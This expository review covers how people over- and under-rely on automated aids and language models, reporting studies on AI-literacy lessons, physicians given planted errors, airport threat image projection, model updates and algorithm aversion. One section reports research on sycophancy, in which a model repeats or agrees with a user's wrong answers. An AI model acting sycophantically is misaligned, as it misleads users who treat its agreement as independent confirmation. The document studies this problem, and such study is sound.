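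Drivers could recognise the motorway situations on sight and in time to act, which was not possible with the look-alike weapons or the unstable skin-lesion scores. Whether drivers stop working on a side task is a limited measure, since someone can stop and still brake too late. But it recorded behaviour at the moments that mattered, which a trust rating cannot do.

The drivers with the idealised description eventually learned to put the task aside in the same situations, but only after the system had failed once. That first unexpected failure lowers a driver's confidence in the system when it happens in a simulator, but it could cause a crash on a real motorway. A description that prepares drivers for it is therefore valuable even if they would later have learned the same thing from experience.

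## Teaching people how language models fail

A driver who has read about a car's limits can stop playing a game when a white truck appears ahead. Users of language models get fewer clues that a failure is likely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the models present invented facts in the same fluent, often confident language as true ones. The models also handle so many subjects that users may think them competent at everything. A trainer could stage a failure in each of the AutoCAMS aid's two functions, but not in every subject people ask ChatGPT about.

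Teachers have therefore tried more general lessons. Some explain how the models work and what mistakes they make, some give people practice in judging answers, and some do both. All go further than the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which failed in a randomised trial (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*).

People do learn something from such lessons. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and others in which five three-minute videos increased people's knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training, then scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about AI literacy (knowledge of AI and the ability to use it well), compared with 51.4 for a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same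 amount in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. If so, learning how a model is trained reduced trust little more than a description of its limitations did.

Measuring people's knowledge, trust or intentions doesn't show whether they will reject a wrong answer. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues measured intentions by asking 592 Australian adults how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. To find out how a lesson affects reliance, researchers have to give people some wrong answers and see how they respond.

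### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of a text. The lesson also described ChatGPT's limitations, with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it wisely. The other 17 pupils read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

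The pupils then solved eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger children. For each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four of the eight solutions were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

| Pupils' decisions | Full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
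|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong answer (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored a correct answer (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Adopted ChatGPT's answer, right or wrong | 55.9% | 68.4% |

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong answers. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it significantly increased the share of correct answers that pupils ignored.

Puppart and Aru find the second result hard to explain, but a general reluctance to use ChatGPT's answers fits the figures quite well. They doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced overreliance. Yet overreliance was seven points lower among pupils who read the full text, and with so few pupils, a real reduction of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

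The small sample also leaves the main result very uncertain. By a standard calculation from the published averages and spreads, the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction in overreliance to a 13-point increase. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data do not rule one out. They also excluded five pupils who read the intervention text in under 30 seconds, which should have favoured the lesson, because it may have left a more diligent group to compare with the controls.

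The measure of underreliance also has a flaw. When pupils refused ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the choices, to stop them refusing every time and solving the puzzle alone. A pupil who refused a correct answer to work independently, then reached the same answer, could not select it and counted as underreliant. The full text's advice on careful use may have encouraged some pupils to work this way.

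### Knowing that it errs and seeing the error

The pupils may have lacked the skill to judge ChatGPT's solutions. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then picked the right one only 22 times, or 32 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's solution included an object that weighed minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils adopted its answer and only two found the right one.

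The pupils may also have already known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case correcting the belief that machines do not err would not have helped them. Those who read the full text were more likely than the others to report having learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more likely to report having learned about its limitations.

Taking longer to decide did not make pupils more discerning either. Those who thought longer about wrong solutions adopted fewer of them, but those who thought longer about correct solutions rejected more of them. Puppart and Aru take the first result as a sign that overreliance comes from fast thinking. Given both results, slower pupils seem to have been warier in general, or less able to make up their minds.

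Some other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin significantly reduced overreliance by warning people that a model performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. They also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked better than a general account of how ChatGPT predicts text because it identified a condition under which errors are more likely, whereas the general account applies equally to every puzzle. The experiments also used different tasks and kinds of AI, which could explain the difference too.

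Chiang and Yin then ran an early test of fuller lessons, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors* cites evidence that tutorials about a specific model can help people rely on it more appropriately. But tutorials may not help everyone. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial showing that an AI's advice can be wrong. It improved reliance among people who had overrated their own performance but may have worsened it among those who had underrated themselves. People who already doubt their own answers, and then learn to doubt the AI's, may have little basis for choosing between them.

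### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop that French researchers ran for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at one middle school. The workshop explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent wording is no reason to accept them. The class discussed common problems in models' answers. Small groups then each received a goal and a prompt (the question or instruction a user types) and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

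Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out important information and were likely to produce vague or incomplete answers, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, judge the chatbot's answer, ask follow-up questions and then write a final answer in their own words.

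| What Clerc and colleagues measured | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest difference was in follow-up questions, which workshop pupils asked roughly twice as often. They also judged answers better, being more inclined to call an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt than from an incomplete one. The difference in final scores was small but statistically significant.

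Pupils from the workshop were not detectably better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones when deciding which to accept. Clerc and colleagues suggest that they were more likely to act when they noticed a problem. The pupils' own prompts offer some support for this. In the control group, pupils who replaced a complete prompt with their own wording scored about four points lower than those who kept it, while workshop pupils showed no such drop. Telling pupils to question everything without showing them how to write a better prompt might therefore make their work worse.

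Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the school timetable, not at random. Pupils in one class share teachers and influence one another, but the analysis treated each pupil as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than the rest, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average. These problems could easily explain a difference of one point out of 20. The doubling of follow-up questions is harder to explain this way, though some classes may have been more inquisitive to begin with.

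The experiment was also not quite a test of whether pupils resist wrong advice, because the chatbot's poor answers came mostly from missing information in the prompt. Pupils could often notice that such an answer was too general for the problem, but a confident falsehood would be harder to spot. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or test whether they could.

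The Estonian and French results do not establish that practice works and text does not. The workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as the reading, and it contained explanation as well as practice. The pupils also differed in age and did different tasks. Nobody in either experiment received practice without explanation, or an explanation as long as the workshop.

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared teaching people about AI through an interactive simulation with teaching them through static text. Both groups improved, and which did better depended on the topic. When the task was to identify a problem with the worldview in a model's output, for example, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.70 with static text and from 0.46 to 0.65 with the simulation. These were tests of knowledge, and an interactive lesson may have more of an advantage when people have to use a model and decide what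 to do with its answers. In the French workshop, at least, behaviour changed more clearly than opinions. Pupils' reported trust in AI and understanding of it hardly changed, and neither had a detectable relation to their scores.

### When the model repeats the user's mistake

The errors in the Estonian puzzles were the same for every pupil. In an ordinary conversation, a language model's errors also depend on what the user has told it. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

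People often check their answers by seeing whether a model agrees, and sycophancy makes this check unreliable. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and consults a model that is right 80 percent of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, an answer they agree on is right about 90 percent of the time. If the model instead repeats the user's answer on half the questions and answers the rest independently, an answer they agree on is right only 78 percent of the time. The user then has less reason to be reassured by the model's agreement, even though it agrees more often.

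Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training could reduce the problem. They asked 60 people with little chatbot experience (average age 50) to rank items in imaginary survival scenarios. Participants ranked the items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

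All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, including keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking the model to criticise their ideas and asking for evidence. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment measured only what the detailed training added.

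Participants who began with worse rankings received worse advice. Each additional item in a participant's ranking that the experts had not chosen was associated with, on average, about 0.25 more wrong items in the model's recommendations. People and models may make some of the same mistakes independently, so this does not prove that the model copied the participants' errors. But the final ranking was less accurate when more of a participant's errors reappeared in the model's advice.

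After the detailed training, the model was much less likely to put a participant's wrong items in exactly the same positions as the participant had. The odds of this fell by about three quarters, relative to the change in the control group. But the model repeated just as many of the wrong items as before, in different positions, and participants' final rankings did not become detectably more accurate. The trained group's ordering of wrong items had also matched the model's more closely at the start, so part of the improvement may have been a return to more typical values.

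Keeping one's own opinion out of the prompts for a whole conversation takes discipline, and people who want help with a ranking naturally show it to the model. Koyuturk and colleagues also suspect that some of the repetition occurs because words already in a conversation become more likely to appear again, whatever the user thinks of them, rather than because the model is agreeing with the user. They conclude that training users may not be enough and that developers need to change the systems as well. Users can avoid part of the problem by starting a new conversation and asking the question without mentioning an answer, although this experiment did not test that method separately.

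### Trained physicians and planted errors

Physicians know far more about diagnosis than the Estonian pupils knew about competition puzzles, and some have had much longer training in AI. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

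*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a study in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. Half of them could see its original recommendations for every case, and for the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups chose to consult GPT-4o.

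Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians who received the planted errors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, reasoning scores on them were about 28 points lower.

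So 20 hours of training, including practice, did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because both groups had received it. Testing that would require a comparison with untrained physicians, who might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The trial also does not show whether it mattered that the errors came from a machine. A misleading laboratory report or a colleague's mistaken opinion might have lowered the scores just as much. If physicians followed the errors because they put special faith in machines, a course on AI could help by correcting that faith, but if they would have followed the same errors in a textbook, the course would address the wrong cause. Researchers could test this by presenting the same errors to some physicians as a machine's advice and to others as a colleague's.

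Another problem with calling the whole difference automation bias is that physicians who saw planted errors also lacked the good advice that the others had on those cases. In the same group's companion trial of 58 trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. If good advice helped as much here, losing it on three of the six cases would lower the average by about 14 points, even if the physician recognised and ignored every planted error.

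The match with the 14 points in the trial is partly luck, since the trials differed in their participants and overall scores. It still means the gap could have arisen without anyone being misled. Counting the physicians who gave the planted diagnosis as their own would provide better evidence of automation bias than the difference in scores.

The companion trial also shows that trained physicians can rely on a model too little. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. They must have rejected, overlooked or never asked for a lot of good advice.

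Medical students seem to have similar trouble telling good influence from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a practice case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and declined for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did. They apparently knew that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it cannot show what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss such cases with students afterwards, which would also give them the feedback they need to learn from a model's errors.

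### Training and the EU's AI Act

Some of this training is legally required. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such measures.

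Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

The closest test of that second idea is Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, which long predates language models. In it, lessons about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The evidence for general AI literacy is weaker, because the Estonian pupils reported knowing more about ChatGPT but still adopted nearly half of its wrong answers. Neither article specifies what a lesson must contain or how to test its effect, so an employer could teach staff a lot about AI without finding out whether they catch its mistakes.

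## Whether the gains last

A test at the end of a course can show whether staff catch an aid's mistakes that day, but they may go on to use the aid for years. Their attention may flag within hours, or they may forget the lesson over weeks or months. After a long run of correct advice, they may decide that checking is wasted effort. The developer may also change the system, which may then make different mistakes from the ones staff learned about.

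### Within a working session

The best evidence about the first few hours comes from AutoCAMS. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had met an early failure checked more than the others for two hours, even as their trust recovered. In the missed-fault experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the gap between the groups narrowed because the warned-only group improved, not because the group trained with failures got worse.

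In the two-hour sessions, a fault occurred about every six minutes, and an alarm told the students when to check. People in many jobs have much less to keep them alert. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, people who watch for something that rarely appears often get worse at it within 30 minutes. The European Union limits airport staff to 20 minutes at a time inspecting X-ray images of baggage, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Staying careful for two hours in AutoCAMS therefore doesn't show that an operator would stay careful through a quiet night shift.

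### After days or months

Researchers have rarely tested failure training after a long delay. The French pupils solved their science problems two days after the workshop. The 45 people in the 2016 comparison of false diagnoses and missed faults returned after a week, the longest gap between staged failures and a test of behaviour in any experiment described so far. Their training still affected how they responded to failures, though not always for the better.

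Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, proposed a longer test for drivers. Some would practise only routine situations in a simulator, while others would also meet extreme ones, including failures of the car's assistance system. All would return about a month later, once they had had time to forget, and face both familiar and new situations. The proposal contains no results.

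Studies of adaptive cruise control cover longer periods, but their participants kept using the system, so the results reflect both remembering and further learning. The longest study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (2022), followed 39 people for six months after they bought their first car with the feature. The drivers took a test of their understanding at the start and five more times. On average they improved, mainly because they learned more about what the system could not do.

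Drivers who knew little at the start did not improve, however, and some knew less after six months. Some were also very confident in what they thought they knew. Ordinary use evidently does not correct everyone, perhaps because some drivers never encounter a limitation or don't recognise one when they do.

A smaller simulator study suggests that the kind of experience matters as well as the amount. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023), 16 people new to adaptive cruise control drove four times, about a week apart. Each drive included five situations that might test the system's limits. One group faced only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also faced rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. The group that faced both kinds understood the system as well after one drive as the other group did after four.

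The second group stayed ahead throughout, but it also kept meeting rare situations, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage would have lasted without them. It measured knowledge, which may not carry over to behaviour. In the six-month study, drivers' knowledge scores did not predict how they handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end, although the sample was small. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, which had novices drive three times at weekly intervals, found that showing drivers the automation's limits improved some of their knowledge but had little effect on how they drove in risky events.

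The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from Beggiato's work on cruise control. In the simulator study in his thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, one group of drivers had read about problems that never occurred. By the second of three drives, they were less alert to the situations in which they had expected trouble, which was harmless because the problems were fictitious.

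Drivers also seem to forget real limitations, which could be dangerous. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months in a car with adaptive cruise control. Their trust grew quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget the limitations they had read about but not encountered.

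Explanations are most useful for failures that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but this study suggests that those are the failures people forget. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users periodically, for example through the car's display. They did not test whether reminders work, and a driver who sees the same message every month may stop reading it.

### Through a long run of correct advice

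Even someone who remembers that an aid can fail may stop checking it if skipping a check almost never causes harm. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. The table shows how long a user might go without encountering a failure, assuming failures occur at random.

| How often the aid is wrong | Chance of no failure in 20 cases | In 100 cases | In 1,000 cases |
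|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 12% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 case in 100 | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If an aid errs on average once in 1,000 cases, more than a third of users would see no failure in their first 1,000 cases. According to a National Academies presentation on automation, a typical user may never encounter a very rare failure. Such users could conclude from experience that the aid is perfect, and most would never be harmed by that belief.

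Direct evidence that behaviour decays in this way is thin. Neither trust nor checking fell during the long run of correct diagnoses in the two-hour AutoCAMS sessions. *Designer Driving* (Kazi et al.) reports that trust rose over ten days among simulator drivers whose cruise control always worked, but the study had only 15 drivers, divided among three levels of reliability. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of self-driving cars being tested in California, in which reaction times were longer when the cars had travelled further. Growing trust could explain this correlation, but so could other factors.

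Encountering a system's limits again seems to counteract the drift back toward believing it does not err. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a study of repeated use, found that the kinds of limits drivers encountered, and how often they encountered them, affected how they intervened later. An employer whose automated aid rarely fails could therefore try introducing failures deliberately.

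### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports face a similar problem, since a screener may inspect baggage for years without seeing a bomb. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, partly because they become less inclined to report them. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message revealing that the item was a test and whether they caught it. The system also records the result so that managers can monitor performance.

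The idea behind threat image projection (TIP) is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a remark that the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar operators and industrial inspectors. United Kingdom regulations now provide for the use of TIP with cabin baggage, and the company QinetiQ reports in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the scheme for over 20 years.

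Planted threats give screeners practice and feedback, which real threats rarely do. They may also change screeners' incentives. A screener who knows that real bombs are extremely rare still has a reason to look carefully, because a test could come at any moment and the system will record a miss. In principle, planted threats can therefore sustain checking without making anyone overestimate the real danger.

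The same arithmetic applies to an automated aid. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an employer plants an error in about one case in 50, the chance of seeing no error in 100 cases falls from 90 percent to 12 percent.

It is uncertain how much planted threats improve detection, even though they are widely used. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, cite earlier studies as evidence of a benefit, but their own experiment did not compare screeners who worked with and without planted threats. QinetiQ lists better vigilance and motivation among the advantages, but it is describing its own service. It is plausible that screeners catch more threats when they see them more often. Screeners at the airport in the 2025 study caught about 88 percent of the planted threats, but that figure doesn't show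 how many they would have caught if tests had been rarer.

Planted threats do not prevent fatigue either. CASRA cites a study of working screeners, based on records from threat image projection, in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The screeners were working under the system at the time, though it may have made the decline smaller.

A planted threat can also look artificial. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lines up. Screeners have reported catching some tests for this reason. In earlier work by the same researchers, about one image in six had such a flaw. The rate was 45 percent when the system projected threats among loose items in a tray and 7 percent when it projected them into bags.

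Riz à Porta and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 83 professional screeners a selection from 600 of these images, mixed with ordinary ones. Threats that lined up badly with other items were easier to detect, but those in implausible positions were not measurably easier. They estimated that without the alignment flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent, so the flaws make screeners look only slightly better than they are.

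A more serious possibility is that screeners learn to look for the flaws and miss real weapons, which have none. The experiment could not test this, because all its threats were projected. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats into moderately complex bags, where the flaws are less common.

A hospital or power plant could borrow the method by occasionally altering an aid's output and revealing the change before anyone acted on it. This would be riskier than projecting an image of a bomb that isn't there, because the planted error could harm a patient if the correction failed to arrive. The software would therefore have to block any action until the user had seen the correction. Staff might also lose time on the tests and begin to reject correct advice because they suspected it was planted.

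Realism could also be harder to achieve. A test bomb looks much like a real one, but an error that a trainer invents for a language model may differ from the errors the model makes by itself. Staff who learned to catch the trainer's errors could look well prepared and still miss the model's own.

### After the system changes

A user who remembers the lesson and keeps checking may still miss errors because the aid has changed. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but worsen the joint performance of the person and the AI, if the AI's new errors conflict with what the person has learned.

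The invented soldier detector shows how this can happen. Its user has learned to check all 20 shadowed pictures in every 100 and corrects any errors there. An update then nearly eliminates errors in the shadowed pictures but adds a few in the others.

| Out of 100 pictures | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 20 shadowed pictures | 8 | 1 |
| Errors in the 80 clear pictures | 2 | 5 |
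| Correct answers from the detector alone | 90 | 94 |
| Correct answers after the user checks the shadowed pictures | 98 | 95 |

The detector now gets four more pictures right, but the final result has three fewer correct. The user spends all the checking time on pictures that the detector nearly always gets right. Someone who had never heard about shadows and checked 20 pictures at random would do slightly better, with about 95.2 correct on average.

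What people learn about a language model's errors can go out of date. A pupil who saw ChatGPT include an object weighing minus 200 grams in a puzzle in 2025 might reasonably have concluded that such models cannot be trusted with sums. By late 2026, simple mathematics was among the things they did best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction in a picture or miscounting objects.

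That percentage depends on how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't mean that 73 percent of the mistakes in everyday use are visual. More than half of the questions included an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. But the models did score much lower in vision, averaging 83 percent on the original version of each question, compared with 98 percent in mathematics and rule-following.

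People showed the reverse pattern on a larger set of candidate questions, answering 76 percent correctly in mathematics and 84 percent in vision. Users who judge a model by what they find hard will therefore tend to check its sums and accept its description of a photograph. The test also undermines the assumption that the same cases are easy for the user and the aid. That assumption is why errors on easy cases damage trust so much.

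The kinds of questions a model gets wrong can change from one version to the next. Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models answered four closely related versions of a question, with four attempts at each. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 33 percent of the groups of spatial questions, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for 74 percent. On reasoning and language, the two scored 82 and 83 percent. A user who had learned to distrust the older model on spatial questions would have much less reason to distrust the newer one on them, but as much reason as before to be cautious about its reasoning.

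The pattern can change even without an update, because many models let users choose how long they reason before answering. At its high setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was far more consistent in mathematics (97.5 percent) than in vision (69.9 percent), but at its low setting it was less consistent in mathematics (55.1 percent) than in vision (66.8 percent). An employee who learned at one setting which of the two was weaker would be wrong at the other.

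Switching to a better model can also bring new weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compared models on 21 visual abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. A company that switched from Qwen to Astra because it was stronger overall might need to start warning its staff about mistakes with colour.

Showing users a current failure may not teach them much. Among the twelve most consistent models, most four-question groups that caused any failure had only one question that did so. A user who watches a model miscount the mugs in one photograph therefore learns little about whether it will miscount them in a similar one. A broader lesson, such as that models count objects in pictures less reliably than they add numbers, would be more useful, but teachers would have to revise it as the models change.

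Users may not notice such changes on their own. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, participants' trust did not follow an assistant's changing accuracy, even though they learned the correct answer every time. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, advises developers who expect to upgrade a system to make design changes clear to existing users. A note that the new version is "more accurate" would not be enough for the soldier detector's user, who needs to know that its errors now occur outside the shadows. If the developer doesn't explain this, an employer could rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers after each update and tell staff which ones the aid now gets wrong.

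## When correction turns into rejecting good advice

Reminders, planted errors and notes about updates all draw attention to an aid's mistakes, which can also lead people to reject correct advice. Students in the soldier studies came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err, and a single error can be enough to cause this distrust in someone with an all-or-none belief. The harm depends on how good the aid is and what people do when they ignore it.

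### Betting on a person or a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this problem with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted, as a percentile, how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

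About a quarter of the participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another quarter made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, another group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten of the paid forecasts they were about to make. They earned $1 for each counted forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

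People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more (an average of $1.78 rather than $1.38). The same thing happened when people predicted how US states ranked in airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Seeing the human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

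Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. It was not significant in the first airline study, but it was in a larger repeat with 1,036 people.

After the first study, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The last row shows how often each forecaster actually did, calculated from the average bonuses.

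| What participants had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own results | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | **18%** | **14%** |

Seeing the model's results therefore made people's opinion of it more accurate but their choice worse. Those who had seen only the model's results now rated it below themselves because they still overestimated their own forecasting. Given that belief, it made sense for them to bet on themselves. A trainer who shows people an aid's errors without testing them on the same cases could likewise correct their opinion of the aid but leave them overconfident in their own judgment.

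This does not explain the choices of people who saw both sets of results. They still rated the model slightly above themselves but were among the least likely to choose it. They gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice. In the larger airline study, though, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it even when they expected it to get more forecasts exactly right than they would. Of these people, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55 percent if they had.

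One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting research, also lists doubt that algorithms can learn and inflated initial expectations as likely causes of aversion. People who doubt that a model can learn might see its error as a permanent defect, but the same error by a person as a lapse. However, participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes either.

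### Limits of the effect

People keep using some algorithms that err. In experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people's aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. A 2021 study by Renier and others, cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), seems to conflict with this. It found that people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans, however severe the error was. The two findings may be compatible if people react to any single error but also consider the overall size of the errors when they learn it.

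Having some control over the result also helps. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An employer could allow adjustments with little loss of accuracy, provided they stayed small.

People do not always forgive human advisers either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid course, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return, even though the final schedule was always correct. The AI in this experiment never made a mistake, so the results do not show whether people would have punished the AI or the adviser more for an error. But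 they suggest that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have been lenient partly because the human forecaster was an amateur, often the participant.

People also reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with distrust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The article calls this algorithm aversion but acknowledges that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it. In that case, reassuring them about the machine would not help much.

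### When less reliance pays

Participants in the forecasting studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Most users of an aid decide case by case, so they could in principle reject its bad advice and keep the good. A short calculation shows how well they must tell bad advice from good before extra doubt improves their results.

Let r be the probability that the aid is right and h the probability that the person, deciding alone, is right. Assume that the two make their mistakes independently. The person follows a share F of the aid's right advice and a share G of its wrong advice, and otherwise decides alone. The final answer can then be correct in three ways:

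- Both the aid and the person are right, which happens with probability r·h. It makes no difference whom the person relies on.
- The aid is right and the person alone would be wrong, with probability r·(1 − h). The answer is correct only if the person follows the advice.
- The aid is wrong and the person alone would be right, with probability (1 − r)·h. The answer is correct only if the person ignores the advice.

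Adding these gives:

accuracy = r·h + r·(1 − h)·F + (1 − r)·h·(1 − G)

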